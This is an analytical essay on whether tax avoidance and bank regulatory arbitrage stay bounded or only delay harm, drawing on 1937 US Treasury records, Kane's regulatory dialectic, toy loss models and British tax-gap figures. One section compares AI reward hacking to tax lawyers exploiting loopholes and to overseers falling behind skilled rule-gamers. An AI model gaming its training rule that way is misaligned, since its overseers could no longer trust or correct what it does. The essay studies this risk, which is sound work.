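# Whether the history of tax avoidance and bank regulation shows rule-gaming to be bounded or only delayed

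## The question and the two readings

Tax avoidance and regulatory arbitrage are ways of complying with a rule while defeating its purpose. Tax authorities and bank regulators have spent about a century trying to contain them, often against lawyers, accountants and bankers who earn more than they do and know the rules at least as well. These advisers have often succeeded in helping companies shift profits to countries that barely tax them, and banks shift risks to wherever regulators require less capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses).

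Yet the systems mostly work. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, estimates in *Tax gaps* (2026) that it collected 93.6% of the tax due in 2024–25. Most banks stay open in most years. Perhaps the overseers, the people who set, check and enforce the rules, keep the damage within limits. Or the damage may build up unseen and arrive late, as many people concluded after the banking crisis of 2008. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a surprising amount of it is about what "within limits" means.

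### The terms, with examples

In the spring of 1937, US income tax receipts fell short of the budget estimates, and the Treasury investigated why. Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau sent President Roosevelt a letter listing eight devices that rich taxpayers were using to reduce their taxes. Congress responded by setting up the Joint Committee on Tax Evasion and Avoidance (1937), which reprinted the letter. The cases in the letter still illustrate most of the vocabulary.

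*Avoidance* means arranging one's affairs within the letter of a rule to escape what its makers meant it to require. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) similarly defines it as operating "within the letter, but not the spirit, of the law". One man on Morgenthau's list had put his yacht and a portfolio of securities into a private company. He rented the yacht back for far less than its upkeep, and the company deducted the crew's wages from its investment income, which he could not have done if he had owned the yacht himself.

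*Evasion* means escaping a rule by breaking it, usually by hiding facts. For example, five prominent Americans claimed deductions for interest on loans from insurance companies in the Bahamas, though nobody had really paid any interest. The border between avoidance and evasion is blurry in practice. Roosevelt wrote that some of the 1937 methods had "the color of legality" and that others were on the border line.

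*Regulatory arbitrage* means moving an activity into a form or place where a lighter rule applies, without changing its economic substance. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, gives an example. A bank owns a share worth $100, and the rules make it hold extra capital at a cost of 1%, so the position costs $101. A derivative (a contract whose value follows the share's) gives the bank the same gains and losses but carries a charge of 0.5%, for a total of $100.50. The bank switches to the derivative and saves 50 cents.

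Partnoy is interested in the 50 cents because it does not go away. In ordinary arbitrage, traders buy the cheap item and sell the expensive one until the two prices meet and the opportunity disappears. Trading cannot close a gap that comes from a difference in rules, so the gap lasts until somebody changes the rules. *Gaming*, which means meeting a rule or a measure while defeating its purpose, will therefore usually continue until somebody stops it or some other cost limits it.

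A *scheme* is one repeatable method of avoidance. A popular scheme in the 1930s was to split a family's income among many trusts so that each share fell into a low tax bracket. One taxpayer set up 64 trusts for four relatives and claimed to have saved them more than $485,000 in a year.

*Closure* is the point at which a law, ruling or enforcement action makes a scheme unprofitable, and the *lag* is the time from first use to closure. The lag can be very short. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Hacking the Tax Code*, recalls that when the US tax law of December 2017 capped the deduction for property taxes starting in 2018, people tried to pay their 2018 bills early. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruled before the end of 2017 that most of these prepayments did not count.

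It can also take decades. From 1913 on, Congress tried to tax people who kept investment income in private companies to escape the higher rates on large personal incomes. The early laws required the government to prove that the purpose was avoidance, which was hard. Congress didn't adopt a mechanical test until 1934. Under that test, a company owed a special surtax on the profits it kept, regardless of its owners' intent, if five or fewer people owned more than half of it and at least 80% of its gross income came from dividends, interest and similar sources.

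*Displacement* occurs when one scheme is closed and the gaming moves to another scheme, tax, place or type of firm. After the 1934 law, one company arranged to earn 23% of its income from commodity speculation, which left 77% from investments, just under the law's threshold. The committee proposed counting commodity gains toward the threshold as well. It also tried to anticipate the next scheme by proposing to count rents unless they made up half of a company's income, because otherwise an owner could avoid the law by buying enough property to earn "say 21 percent" in rent. In banking, the gaming may move to another type of firm. Partnoy cites an estimate by economists that heavier bank regulation explains more than half of the then recent growth in shadow banking, which is bank-like lending outside the rules for banks.

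### Two ways to read the record

On the bounded reading, oversight keeps the total harm from gaming within limits the system can bear. Individual schemes may be outrageous, but authorities find and close them, and tax revenue keeps coming in. For example, the UK government made more than 40 legislative changes against evasion, avoidance and other non-compliance between 2010 and 2015, and reported that the number of schemes disclosed under its mandatory disclosure rules had fallen by 95%.

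Companies also have reasons not to game rules. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019), law professor Elizabeth Pollman asked why companies do not engage in more regulatory arbitrage, given its benefits. She started from fellow legal scholar Victor Fleischer's earlier list of constraints, which includes legal limits, the cost of doing the deal, professional and ethical norms, and politics. Most people never try to game the rules at all. Morgenthau thought that the great bulk of the 5.5 million returns filed were honest.

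The 80% test supports this reading more strongly than it first appears to. Only 374 of the 4,457 company returns analyzed in the committee's report showed any income subject to the surtax, but many companies had avoided it by paying their profits out as dividends, which is what Congress wanted. The Treasury estimated that for 1934 the surtax itself brought in $1.8 million, while shareholders owed another $33.9 million in income tax on the extra dividends.

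On the delayed reading, oversight only postpones the harm, which then arrives through new schemes or in one large failure. The 1937 papers also contain evidence for this reading. Morgenthau wrote that Congress had "effectively put a stop to many evasive devices" in 1933 and 1934, then listed eight that needed attention in 1937. He hoped the next session would "finally close any further loopholes". Nobody who has followed tax law since would expect any session to do that, because advisers devise new schemes first and the legislature responds after the revenue is lost.

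The worry about banks goes beyond lost money. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces how a calculating attitude to compliance spread from offshore finance to the center of the economy, and argues that this systematically undermines society's ability to manage risks collectively. But he does not think regulation is futile, and he complains that people now encourage that belief by applying the term "regulatory arbitrage" to all legal avoidance throughout history. The delayed reading does not require that belief either, since putting off a disaster for fifty years is worth a great deal even if the disaster is sure to come.

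### Three claims inside "bounded"

Somebody who says that gaming stays bounded could be making any of these claims:

1. Closure: every scheme eventually stops paying, because a law, ruling or enforcement action ends it.
2. Stable share: the total loss from gaming stays a roughly constant share of what is at stake, such as all the tax due.
3. No ruinous failure: no single failure is large enough to break the system.

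The closure claim is the easiest to support with stories, and it implies very little about the other two. Some invented numbers make this plain. Suppose that advisers devise ten new schemes a year, that each costs the state £50 million a year while it works, and that the authority closes each one after exactly four years. Then forty schemes are running at any moment. In general:

yearly loss = new schemes per year × lag in years × yearly loss per scheme

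Here that comes to £2 billion, or 0.25% of the revenue if the tax due is £800 billion. If the advisers devise twenty schemes a year instead, the authority still closes each one on schedule, so the closure claim holds, but the loss doubles to 0.5%. The share lost keeps rising as long as the number of new schemes grows faster than the tax base. Faster closure may not help. If the authority halves the lag to two years and the displaced advisers double their output again, to forty schemes a year, there are still eighty schemes running at once.

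The closure claim can also be true even if a scheme ends in ruin. Suppose one of those schemes leads many banks to take on the same hidden risk. It costs almost nothing for years, so the yearly losses look small and steady. Then the risk causes large losses, the banks fail together, and the legislature closes the scheme by banning the practice the following spring.

Conversely, a loophole may stay open for half a century while its cost remains a small, steady fraction of revenue. The closure claim would then be false, but the other two claims could still be true. The two readings are therefore not simple opposites. Someone who points to the many shelters courts have struck down and someone who points to the 2008 financial crisis could agree on every fact and still think they disagree.

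### What would count as evidence

Each claim needs its own test. A historian could test the closure claim with a dated list of schemes showing how long each one lasted, including those the authority discovered late. The claim also needs a deadline, such as ten years. Without one it can't be checked, because a defender can always say that an open scheme will close next year.

A scheme would count against closure if the authority fought it for years and failed to stop it, or if everybody got used to it. Schneier points out that when someone subverts a system, those in charge may block the trick, allow it or do nothing, and that if they do nothing, it becomes the normal way of doing things. Court reports and statute books record the schemes that authorities caught, which biases the evidence about closure. Even the 95% fall in British disclosures could mean either that promoters stopped selling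 schemes or that they stopped disclosing them.

Testing the stable-share claim requires a long series of losses from gaming, measured as a share of tax due or bank assets. A flat or falling share over several decades would support the claim, especially if advisers got better over that time, and a persistent rise would count against it. These losses are hard to measure. The obvious series is the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax legally due and the tax collected. HMRC's estimate of the British gap fell from 7.5% in 2005–06 to 6.4% in 2024–25. But HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) also shows that successive editions raised the estimate for a single year, 2022–23, from 4.8% to 5.7% and then to 6.6%, a larger change than the whole fall since 2005–06.

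A worse problem is that the tax gap can hide changes in avoidance. Most of the gap comes from causes such as carelessness and error, and avoidance made up about 1% of it in 2023–24, so avoidance could double without visibly moving the total. TaxWatch (2019), a British research group, also noticed that when HMRC challenges a scheme and loses in court, later users of that scheme drop out of the tax gap because the tax is no longer legally due. The measure is therefore most likely to miss the most successful gaming.

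A single collapse would refute the claim of no ruinous failure, but quiet years support it only a little, since a system heading for collapse has them too. Surviving a severe shock without a public rescue would be stronger evidence. Tax losses mostly just add up, because a man who hides income in 64 trusts does not make his neighbor's tax payment fail. Banks owe money to one another and hold similar assets, so one failure can cause others. Tax avoidance can also spread, which worried Roosevelt, who wrote that successful dodging by a few very rich people encourages others to dodge tax laws and other laws too. That would be slow, however, and an authority would have time to see it coming.

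### Why people who study AI risk care

The history of tax and banking comes up in arguments about AI because it is one of the few long records of overseers facing rule-gamers more skilled than themselves. The people who train an AI system score its behavior by some rule, and the system may find ways to score well that they never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Schneier expects machine-learning systems to find loopholes much as tax attorneys do, because their only constraints are the rules people give them, and people cannot state their goals completely and precisely. If an AI system becomes a stronger optimizer, meaning it is better than its overseers at finding actions that score well under the rule, its overseers will be roughly where tax inspectors have been for a century, so it would be useful to know how well the inspectors did.

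### Loopholes that legislators leave open

The record is a messy test of that because some loopholes are deliberate. Morgenthau called percentage depletion "perhaps the most glaring loophole" in the law of his day. It let oil and mining companies deduct a fixed percentage of their gross income every year, even after they had recovered the full cost of the well or mine. He put the loss at about $75 million a year, roughly eight times the Treasury's estimate of what the three most generous deductions for private investment companies had cost in 1936. Congress had written the deduction into law itself, without being outwitted by any adviser. Morgenthau had asked for its repeal in 1933 without success, and the 1937 committee put the subject off again, citing lack of time.

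A current case is the "look-through" exception in US international tax law. The United States taxes some income of American companies' foreign subsidiaries right away, chiefly passive income such as interest and royalties, to make it harder to shift profits abroad. The exception spares many such payments when they pass between related foreign subsidiaries. Congress enacted it in 2006 as a temporary measure and renewed it repeatedly, and the tax act of July 2025 made it permanent, as the accounting firm EY (2025) reported. Companies could use the exception for almost two decades because Congress chose to allow it, but an observer who knew only how long they had used it might mistake this for a long defeat for the tax authority.

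These cases are hard to sort because people disagree about which provisions count as loopholes. The tax scholar Boris Bittker (1973), in *Income Tax "Loopholes" and Political Rhetoric*, discussed the suggestion that "one man's loophole is another man's relief provision". A workable rule is to ask whether the people with the power to close a scheme wanted to close it. If they wanted to but could not, the case is evidence about how well oversight holds up against skilled rule-gaming, whereas if they were content to leave the scheme open, it is evidence about politics.

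That rule can overrate the overseers, because a gamer who can get a law rewritten doesn't need to find a gap in it. Lobbyists work to get favorable provisions into tax bills, and Schneier regards this as hacking too, aimed at the legislative process.

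## What theories of avoidance and re-regulation predict

The American economist Edward Kane treats lobbying Congress and hunting for loopholes as moves in the same long game, which he calls the *regulatory dialectic*. He has written about it since the early 1980s, and he argues that overseers will always be behind. Other writers have reached similar conclusions from different starting points. Some legal scholars disagree because they think gaming is expensive and risky enough to limit itself to some extent.

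### Kane's regulatory dialectic

Kane (2013), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, borrows his pattern from Hegel's philosophy, in which a thesis provokes an antithesis, the conflict ends in a synthesis, and the synthesis becomes the next thesis. In regulation it works like this:

1. An authority makes a rule, which costs the firms it covers money or freedom.
2. The firms lobby to soften the rule and look for cheaper ways to comply with its words.
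3. The authority notices that the rule no longer does its job and writes a new one.
4. The new rule has its own costs and gaps, so the firms start again.

One of Kane's examples is deposit insurance. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays customers of a failed bank, but only up to a limit for each customer at each bank. Promontory, a company whose founders included two former senior bank regulators, set up a network of banks that swap the excess parts of large deposits, which keeps each customer's balance at any one bank below the limit. One customer could insure as much as $50 million this way. More than 3,000 institutions had joined by the time Kane wrote, and he thought their number protected the practice, because authorities are reluctant to undo an innovation that many people use. High volume gives it "the equivalent of a squatters right".

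Kane claims that avoiders move quickly and creatively while re-regulation is usually slow. Officials don't like to search for loopholes in advance, and they want to see what a loophole does before they close it. They also lack some of the powers of a parent. A parent can punish a child for dodging the spirit of a rule as if the child had disobeyed it, but people who avoid regulations can appeal to a court or vote for different officials.

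Avoiders think they are fast. openDemocracy's *Shadow banking, or why black holes are important* quotes a senior French banker who said in autumn 2008 that he needed "about two hours" to assemble a team to bypass any new rule. He was boasting, and the two hours covered only assembling the team, but few regulators could organise that quickly.

Officials sometimes act quickly too. The IRS dealt with the prepaid property taxes of December 2017 before the year ended. But it only had to interpret a law that Congress had already passed, so Kane's claim about speed is most plausible where closing a scheme requires new legislation.

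He concludes that the game has "no stationary equilibrium" and that regulators will always be "playing from behind". The dialectic implies that the authority never finishes its work, but not that losses keep growing. Whether the yearly loss rises, falls or stays level depends on how many schemes appear, how fast they spread and how long they last, and the four steps don't determine any of these.

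Kane does predict repeated crises in banking, because governments tend to rescue large financial firms, a reason that has little to do with speed. Customers and lenders therefore treat some risky products as safe, and the firms can take risks at the taxpayer's expense. His examples include money market funds and bank-sponsored special-purpose vehicles. A firm can make its rescue more likely by becoming larger, more complicated and better connected. He thinks more openness could reduce the damage, and he wants protected firms to report the value of taxpayers' stake in them honestly and often. Tax avoidance has no close equivalent, since governments don't bail out failed tax shelters, so his theory gives a stronger reason to expect disasters in banking than in tax.

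### Patching while the pressure remains

*Whack-a-Mole is Not a Winnable Game*, a Substack essay, generalizes the argument beyond finance. In whack-a-mole, the player hits each mole as it pops up but never closes a hole, so the game ends only when the timer runs out. The essay argues that rule-makers are in the same position. They can only write and enforce rules, while people who want to get around the rules can try anything. If the law bans drugs by naming specific molecules, for example, a chemist can add a fluorine atom to one of them to make a substance the law doesn't name. Banning the new substance too does nothing about the demand for drugs.

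The main tax example is the American minimum tax. In 1969 the Treasury told Congress that about 155 people with incomes above $200,000 had paid no federal income tax in a recent year. Congress responded with an extra tax on people who made heavy use of certain deductions, which it amended in 18 different years between 1971 and 2009. These amendments are weaker evidence of repeated rule-gaming than their number suggests, because Congress hadn't indexed the tax for inflation and had to keep changing it to spare middle-class people, even if nobody invented a new scheme. Congress had also written the original deductions itself, including the percentage depletion that Morgenthau had complained about.

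Some readers who discussed *Whack-a-Mole is Not a Winnable Game* on the forum LessWrong didn't accept the conclusion. One pointed out that a game with only a hundred possible exploits ends once the designer has banned all hundred. Another thought that every dollar of tax collected is a small win, and compared tax collection to weeding a garden, where the work is never finished but a good gardener can keep the weeds "mostly under control". The weeding comparison seems closer to tax, because nobody has a list of all the ways to avoid income tax and each new law adds some.

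The essay favors changing what people gain from gaming. It suggests a tax on land, for example, because nobody can hide land or move it abroad. Partnoy's derivative is an even simpler case. If the regulator put the same charge on the share and the derivative, the bank would have no reason to switch.

But a redesign can have loopholes too. One reader proposed to defeat the land tax by dividing a house into 100 slivers, each owned by a different shell company, because nobody would pay much for a single sliver. The author replied that countries already value land for property taxes. A second reader described a real redesign, of British train tickets. A ticket from Mortlake to Ash is valid for travel from Clapham Junction to Guildford but costs less than a ticket for that journey. To stop similar tricks involving strange routes, the railways replaced a 2,000-page guide to valid routes with computer-generated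 itineraries, but the reader already knew of new tricks that had resulted.

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, look for a common mechanism behind such cases. They argue that rewarding people for an imperfect *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure, creates pressure that makes the proxy a worse guide to the goal. When test scores stand in for good education, for example, teachers teach to the test. An overseer may then repair or replace the proxy, but people adapt to the new one and the overseer has to start again. This cycle, called the *proxy treadmill*, has the same structure as Kane's dialectic but does not require clever lawyers or even human beings.

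Yet the same research gives some support to the view that rule-gaming is bounded. John and colleagues note that proxy failure is often only partial. One of them, Braganza, had earlier built an agent-based model, a computer simulation of many competing individuals, for *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018). In the model, corruption of the measure tends to settle at a level that depends on how much information the proxy captures about the goal and how much the competitors care about the goal for its own sake. That level could still be intolerably high.

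Competition can stop escalating without an overseer, as it did with peacocks' tails. According to an interview published by the University of Bonn (2023), large tails may have begun as a useful sign of a male's fitness. Females preferred them, so tails kept growing until the disadvantages outweighed the mating advantage.

### The costs of gaming

Tax avoiders must also weigh disadvantages. In the early 1980s the economist Joseph Stiglitz identified four techniques that would let investors escape all tax on their investment income and wages if capital markets were perfect. Fleischer (2010), in *Regulatory Arbitrage*, uses this result to show how much market imperfections limit avoidance. He writes that deal lawyers have thrown away countless brilliant plans because of practical problems.

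Many of those problems are transaction costs in a broad sense, and fees are often the smallest of them. A complicated structure makes a company harder to understand, which makes it easier for managers to hide things from shareholders. It can also make the company rely on other parties. The bank that replaces its share with a derivative needs the derivative's seller to pay. If the bank thinks the risk that the seller won't pay costs it 60 cents, it will keep the share and forgo the 50-cent saving. An investor who wants a say in running the company has another reason to keep the share, because the derivative usually carries no votes.

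Lawmakers can deliberately make avoidance more burdensome. In the 1970s and early 1980s, wealthy doctors and lawyers bought into partnerships that borrowed money to buy property such as an alpaca farm. The investors used the resulting paper losses to shelter their other income from tax. Congress then limited the use of such losses by investors who took no active part in the business. A doctor could escape the limit by working at the farm, but as Fleischer points out, ten hours a month there is a real burden for a busy doctor. The rule made a whole family of schemes less attractive without requiring lawmakers to predict the next one, which partly answers the whack-a-mole argument.

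Fleischer also considers narrow patches "dull but usually effective". He is less impressed by laws that depend on the taxpayer's motive, like those Congress used against private investment companies before 1934.

Fleischer's oldest example is from ancient Rome. Small landowners sold themselves into slavery because slaves paid no tax, and went on farming the same land under a landlord's protection. The emperor Valens banned this in 368, but Rome still lost the revenue. Fleischer quotes the historian Aurelio Bernardi, who wrote that the state's revenue "shrivelled" because powerful men evaded tax or enjoyed immunity, while many poorer people had nothing to pay with.

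The other limits on Fleischer's list are weaker. He calls the professional and ethical constraints on lawyers "almost trivial", and the political constraints are lightest for companies with good connections. Large companies with elite law firms and strong governance push the rules hardest, because they can manage the extra complexity. Fleischer thinks governments could contain regulatory arbitrage better, but he doesn't expect it to disappear.

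Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, adds the risk of a public backlash. In 2017 London's transport authority refused to renew the license of the ride-hailing company Uber, partly because Uber companies had used a software tool elsewhere to evade law enforcement. Uber got a license back in 2018, for a shorter period than normal, after it agreed to new management in London and an independent board. Pollman points out that people can only object to gaming they can see. Millions of people knew about Uber, but hardly anyone outside a bank can follow its derivatives, so the complexity that makes a scheme expensive to run also protects it from public anger.

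### A simple model of the yearly loss

These theories partly concern different quantities. The whack-a-mole argument implies that new schemes will keep arriving, and Kane's argument implies that each will last a long time. The costs Fleischer describes reduce the number of schemes worth starting. They also slow the spread of the rest, because a scheme that needs a custom contract for every client spreads more slowly than one that uses a standard form. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these quantities combine.

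Suppose that r new schemes appear each year. Each one starts by costing the state s pounds a year, and that cost grows at a continuous rate g as more people adopt the scheme. The authority closes it after a lag of D years. A scheme of age a therefore costs s·e^(ga) a year, where e is about 2.718. Once the process has run for longer than D years, schemes of every age from zero to D are running at the same time. Adding up their costs gives:

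yearly loss = r·s·(e^(gD) − 1)/g

If schemes don't grow, this reduces to the earlier formula, r·s·D. Growth makes a big difference. Suppose ten schemes appear each year, each starting at £5 million.

| Growth rate g | What happens to a scheme's cost | Lag D | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays level | 4 years | £0.2 billion |
| 0.7 | doubles each year | 2 years | £0.22 billion |
| 0.7 | doubles each year | 4 years | £1.1 billion |
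| 0.7 | doubles each year | 5 years | £2.3 billion |
| 1.4 | quadruples each year | 4 years | £9.6 billion |

If the values stay fixed, the loss settles at a constant level, even though no scheme lasts and advisers keep inventing new ones. Kane's endless game is therefore compatible with a steady loss. If the tax due is £800 billion, a loss of £1.1 billion is about 0.14% of it, which most finance ministers could tolerate.

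But the level of losses is very sensitive to the growth rate multiplied by the lag. Doubling the number of schemes only doubles the loss, whereas doubling the growth rate makes it almost nine times as large. One extra year of delay doubles the loss. An authority with an excellent record could see its losses multiply because promoters had found a faster way to sell, even if it responded as quickly as before and faced no more schemes.

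The loss's sensitivity to the lag also helps the authority, because halving the lag from four years to two cuts the loss by four-fifths. To restore the old loss, displaced advisers would have to launch about fifty schemes a year instead of ten. When schemes stay the same size, advisers only have to double their output. Shortening the lag therefore helps most against schemes that spread quickly.

The model becomes unrealistic in the last row of the table, where a scheme that starts at £5 million and quadruples every year costs about £1.35 billion a year by the time it closes. Most real schemes would run out of customers first. The model also treats lag and growth as independent, which they probably aren't. A popular tax scheme may attract attention and close sooner, which would limit losses. But if Kane is right about squatters' rights, popularity can also make a scheme harder to close. The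 fastest-growing schemes would then last longest, and total losses could keep rising for years. We need historical evidence to judge which effect is stronger.

### Losses that arrive together

The formula adds up the cost of each scheme as if the schemes were independent, which is reasonable for most tax avoidance but not for banks.

Ten banks that each have a 10% chance of failing in any year will average one failure a year. If the financial system collapses only when at least five fail in the same year, and their failures are independent, it will collapse about once in 600 years. If all ten have instead used the same loophole to take on the same hidden risk, so that they survive or fail together, each bank's chance of failing and the average number of failures stay the same, but the system will collapse about once a decade.

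The dangerous system, in which banks are identical, also looks safer in most years. No bank fails in nine years out of ten. When banks are independent, at least one fails in about two years out of three, which gives regulators regular practice and warnings.

The threshold matters as much as the correlation. The average loss stops being a useful guide when losses beyond some point destroy the means of recovery, for example because the surviving banks can no longer lend or the state can no longer borrow. If ten failures did only ten times the damage of one, the two systems would cost the same in the long run, and a government could save up for the bad years.

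### How little survival proves

The obvious reply is that these systems have lasted a long time, which must count for something. It does, but for less than most people expect. Suppose that the chance of collapse is the same number p every year and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through n years without a collapse is then (1 − p)^n. To find the largest risk that n quiet years leave plausible, set this equal to 5%:

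(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n

This shortcut is called the *rule of three*. If the true yearly risk were higher than 3/n, n years without an event would happen less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the upper limit at 95% confidence.

After seventy years without a collapse, the yearly risk could still be anywhere from almost zero to about 4%. At 4%, the chance of a collapse in the following twenty years is more than half. It would take 300 years without a collapse to bring the upper limit below 1% a year, and no modern banking system is that old.

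The assumption of constant risk is also generous. If banks began using a new product three years ago and it changed the risk, only those three years are evidence about the present system. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few years, but the exact equation gives an upper limit of 63% for the annual risk.

Twenty countries observed for fifty years supply a thousand country-years. If the countries' risks are independent, a thousand country-years without a crisis would lower the upper limit on the yearly risk to 0.3%. But in the autumn of 2008, banks on both sides of the Atlantic got into trouble within weeks of one another, partly because they held the same kinds of assets. Their countries' earlier years without a crisis were therefore closer to one country's record than to twenty independent ones.

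## What long-run revenue and tax gap figures show

Tax is easier to study than banking in one respect, because governments publish how much they collect every year. In most rich countries, revenue has grown faster than the economy since the 1960s. If advisers had kept getting better at defeating the rules and nobody had stopped them, revenue should eventually have fallen relative to the economy.

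### Revenue since 1965

The longest comparable series comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries. According to the OECD's *1. Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), taxes averaged 24.9% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) in 1965 and 32.9% in 2000. The provisional figure for 2024 is 34.1%, the highest on record.

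The true rise was larger than these averages suggest. Only 24 of the 38 countries have figures going back to 1965, and those added later include low-tax countries such as Mexico and Colombia, which lower the average. The original 24 averaged about 36% in 2023.

| Average tax revenue, % of GDP | 1965 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All taxes | 24.9 | 32.9 | 33.7 |
| Personal income tax | 6.8 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
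| Corporate income tax | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Social security contributions | 4.5 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| Value added tax (VAT) | 0.7 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Excise duties | 7.0 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

Corporate tax matters most here because large companies can afford the best advisers. Corporate tax revenue nearly doubled as a share of GDP, even though most OECD countries cut their rates substantially after the mid-1980s. Governments often made up for the cuts by reducing or abolishing reliefs, which also gave advisers less scope to exploit them. Higher profits may explain some of the increase in revenue, but the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies have been steadily escaping the tax.

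One country can also gain tax revenue that another loses. Ireland gets 21.5% of its tax revenue from companies, against an OECD average of 11.9%, and many of those companies are multinationals that book profits there. The OECD average for tax revenue as a share of GDP gives Ireland the same weight as the United States. If a company moves a billion dollars of tax payments from the United States to Ireland, that average rises, because a billion dollars is a much bigger share of Irish GDP.

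The main weakness of the series is that it contains no direct information about losses:

revenue / GDP = (tax due / GDP) × (share of tax due that is collected)

Suppose a state is owed 30% of GDP in tax and collects 95% of it, so its revenue is 28.5% of GDP. Over the following decades it raises its rates until it is owed 40% of GDP, while avoidance and evasion reduce the share it collects to 85%. Its revenue has risen to 34% of GDP even though the share lost has tripled from 5% to 15%, so an economist who looked only at revenue would think the tax system was healthy.

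Governments raised taxes over this period, largely to pay for social security and other public spending. They also relied more on taxes that are hard to avoid. Social security contributions account for about half of the total rise since 1965, and employers usually deduct employees' contributions before paying their wages. Revenue from VAT, which businesses collect on their sales at each stage of production, also grew greatly, though VAT partly replaced older taxes on goods. Total revenue could therefore have kept rising even if skilled avoiders were paying less, because employees and shoppers were paying more.

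### The British tax gap

In principle, the tax gap measures losses directly. HMRC's *1. Tax gaps* (2026) shows the gap growing from £32.8 billion in 2005–06 to £59.2 billion in 2024–25, but falling as a share of the tax due, which more than doubled to £924.4 billion. At the 2005–06 rate of 7.5%, the 2024–25 gap would have been about £10 billion larger.

| Tax | Gap at start | Gap in 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
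| All taxes | 7.5% (2005–06) | 6.4% |
| VAT | 14.1% (2005–06) | 6.6% |
| Excise duties | 8.3% (2005–06) | 5.5% |
| Income tax, National Insurance and capital gains tax | 4.5% (2005–06) | 4.0% |
| Corporation tax | 15.6% (2019–20) | 18.1% |

The drop in the VAT gap is enough to explain the whole fall in the overall tax gap. If the VAT gap had stayed at 14.1%, the overall gap would now be about 7.9%, slightly higher than in 2005–06. The improvement is partly due to a campaign against organized VAT fraud, which is illegal. It is an encouraging sign about oversight, but it has little to do with advisers finding legal ways around the rules.

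Whether the tax gap has risen or fallen also depends on the starting year. The overall gap reached a low of 5.2% in 2017–18, according to *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026), an article from the British accountants' institute ICAEW. So both HMRC's long-term fall and the overall rise since then in TaxWatch's *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (2026) can be accurate.

Small companies account for much of the recent rise. HMRC's *5. Tax gaps* (2026) puts their corporation tax gap at 24.3% in 2018–19 and 44.6% in 2024–25. HMRC bases these estimates on audits of randomly chosen companies. In 2018–19 the audits found that 20% of small companies had declared too little tax, rising to 55% four years later.

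Either small companies became far more careless or dishonest in four years, or inspectors got better at finding and recording what was wrong. HMRC thinks both may have happened but cannot reliably separate them. It improved its data collection in 2019–20 and warns that the earlier figures may be too low.

A rough calculation shows how much an undercount in 2018–19 would matter. TaxWatch puts the increase in small companies' missing corporation tax since that year at £12.7 billion, which implies that about £4.6 billion was missing then. If that was 24.3% of what they owed, they paid about £14.3 billion. If 44.6% was really missing even then and inspectors failed to notice, the missing amount would have been about £11.5 billion, or £7 billion more than HMRC's estimate. The extra £7 billion is roughly 1% of all the tax due in Britain at the time, and would account for most of the apparent rise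 since 2017–18.

This is an extreme assumption, but some of the rise probably comes from better measurement. Even if none of it does, the published gap has stayed between about 5% and 7.5% for two decades. If losses were compounding, as they do in the model where schemes spread faster than the authority can close them, two decades should have been long enough for the growth to show.

### Why large companies look so compliant

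Most of the British tax gap involves people who are not especially good at gaming rules. Small businesses account for 62% of it, up from 40% in 2017–18. In figures HMRC published in June 2026, the largest part by behavior is failure to take reasonable care, such as losing receipts, at 35%, followed by error at 16% and evasion at 12%.

Large companies, which have the best advice, fail to pay only 4.3% of the corporation tax they owe. Their tax gap fell from 8.7% in 2005–06 to 3.0% in 2017–18 before rising again. This could be the best evidence in the series that rule-gaming is bounded, since the companies best able to game the rules appear to do the least damage.

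HMRC watches large companies more closely than small ones. In 2024–25, large companies underpaid about £4.9 billion of corporation tax before HMRC intervened, and HMRC expects to recover £2.7 billion (55%) of it. Small companies underpaid £17.1 billion, of which it expects to recover only £0.2 billion (about 1%). Looking at all taxes in *Tax gap 2026*, Lacey (2026) of the campaign group Tax Justice UK, a critic of corporate tax dodging, credits HMRC's specialist unit for big businesses with recovering £16 billion and estimates that big businesses' part of the tax gap would otherwise be almost three times as large.

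These recoveries are evidence that an overseer can limit the damage from well-advised opponents if it concentrates its staff on them. But a large company's tax gap can also be small because its advisers have reduced the amount of tax due.

### When the authority loses in court

HMRC counts tax as due if a person would pay it when complying with both the letter of the law and HMRC's view of what Parliament intended (HMRC, *The tax gap and compliance yield*, 2021). The tax gap therefore includes some avoidance, but not schemes that the courts uphold.

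Suppose that £100 is due, HMRC collects £92, and £3 of the missing £8 comes from one scheme. The gap is 8%. Two things might then happen:

- The courts uphold the scheme. Now only £97 is due, HMRC still collects £92, and the gap falls to 5.2%.
- Parliament closes the scheme. The full £100 is due, HMRC collects £95, and the gap falls to 5%.

A complete defeat and a complete victory reduce the gap by almost the same amount. The £3 difference appears in the revenue, but nobody could distinguish it from ordinary economic fluctuations.

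Some critics think the definition instead makes the gap too large. McKie & Co's *Rudge Revenue Review Issue XIX* (2021), from a British tax consultancy, objects that the "spirit of the law" only ever increases the tax that HMRC treats as due. If the letter of the law produces a bill that Parliament never intended, HMRC still counts the whole bill. The gap also includes disputed sums, classed as "legal interpretation", some of which taxpayers may not owe. The complaint is fair, and the gap may therefore overstate losses from disputes still in progress while omitting losses from disputes that HMRC has lost.

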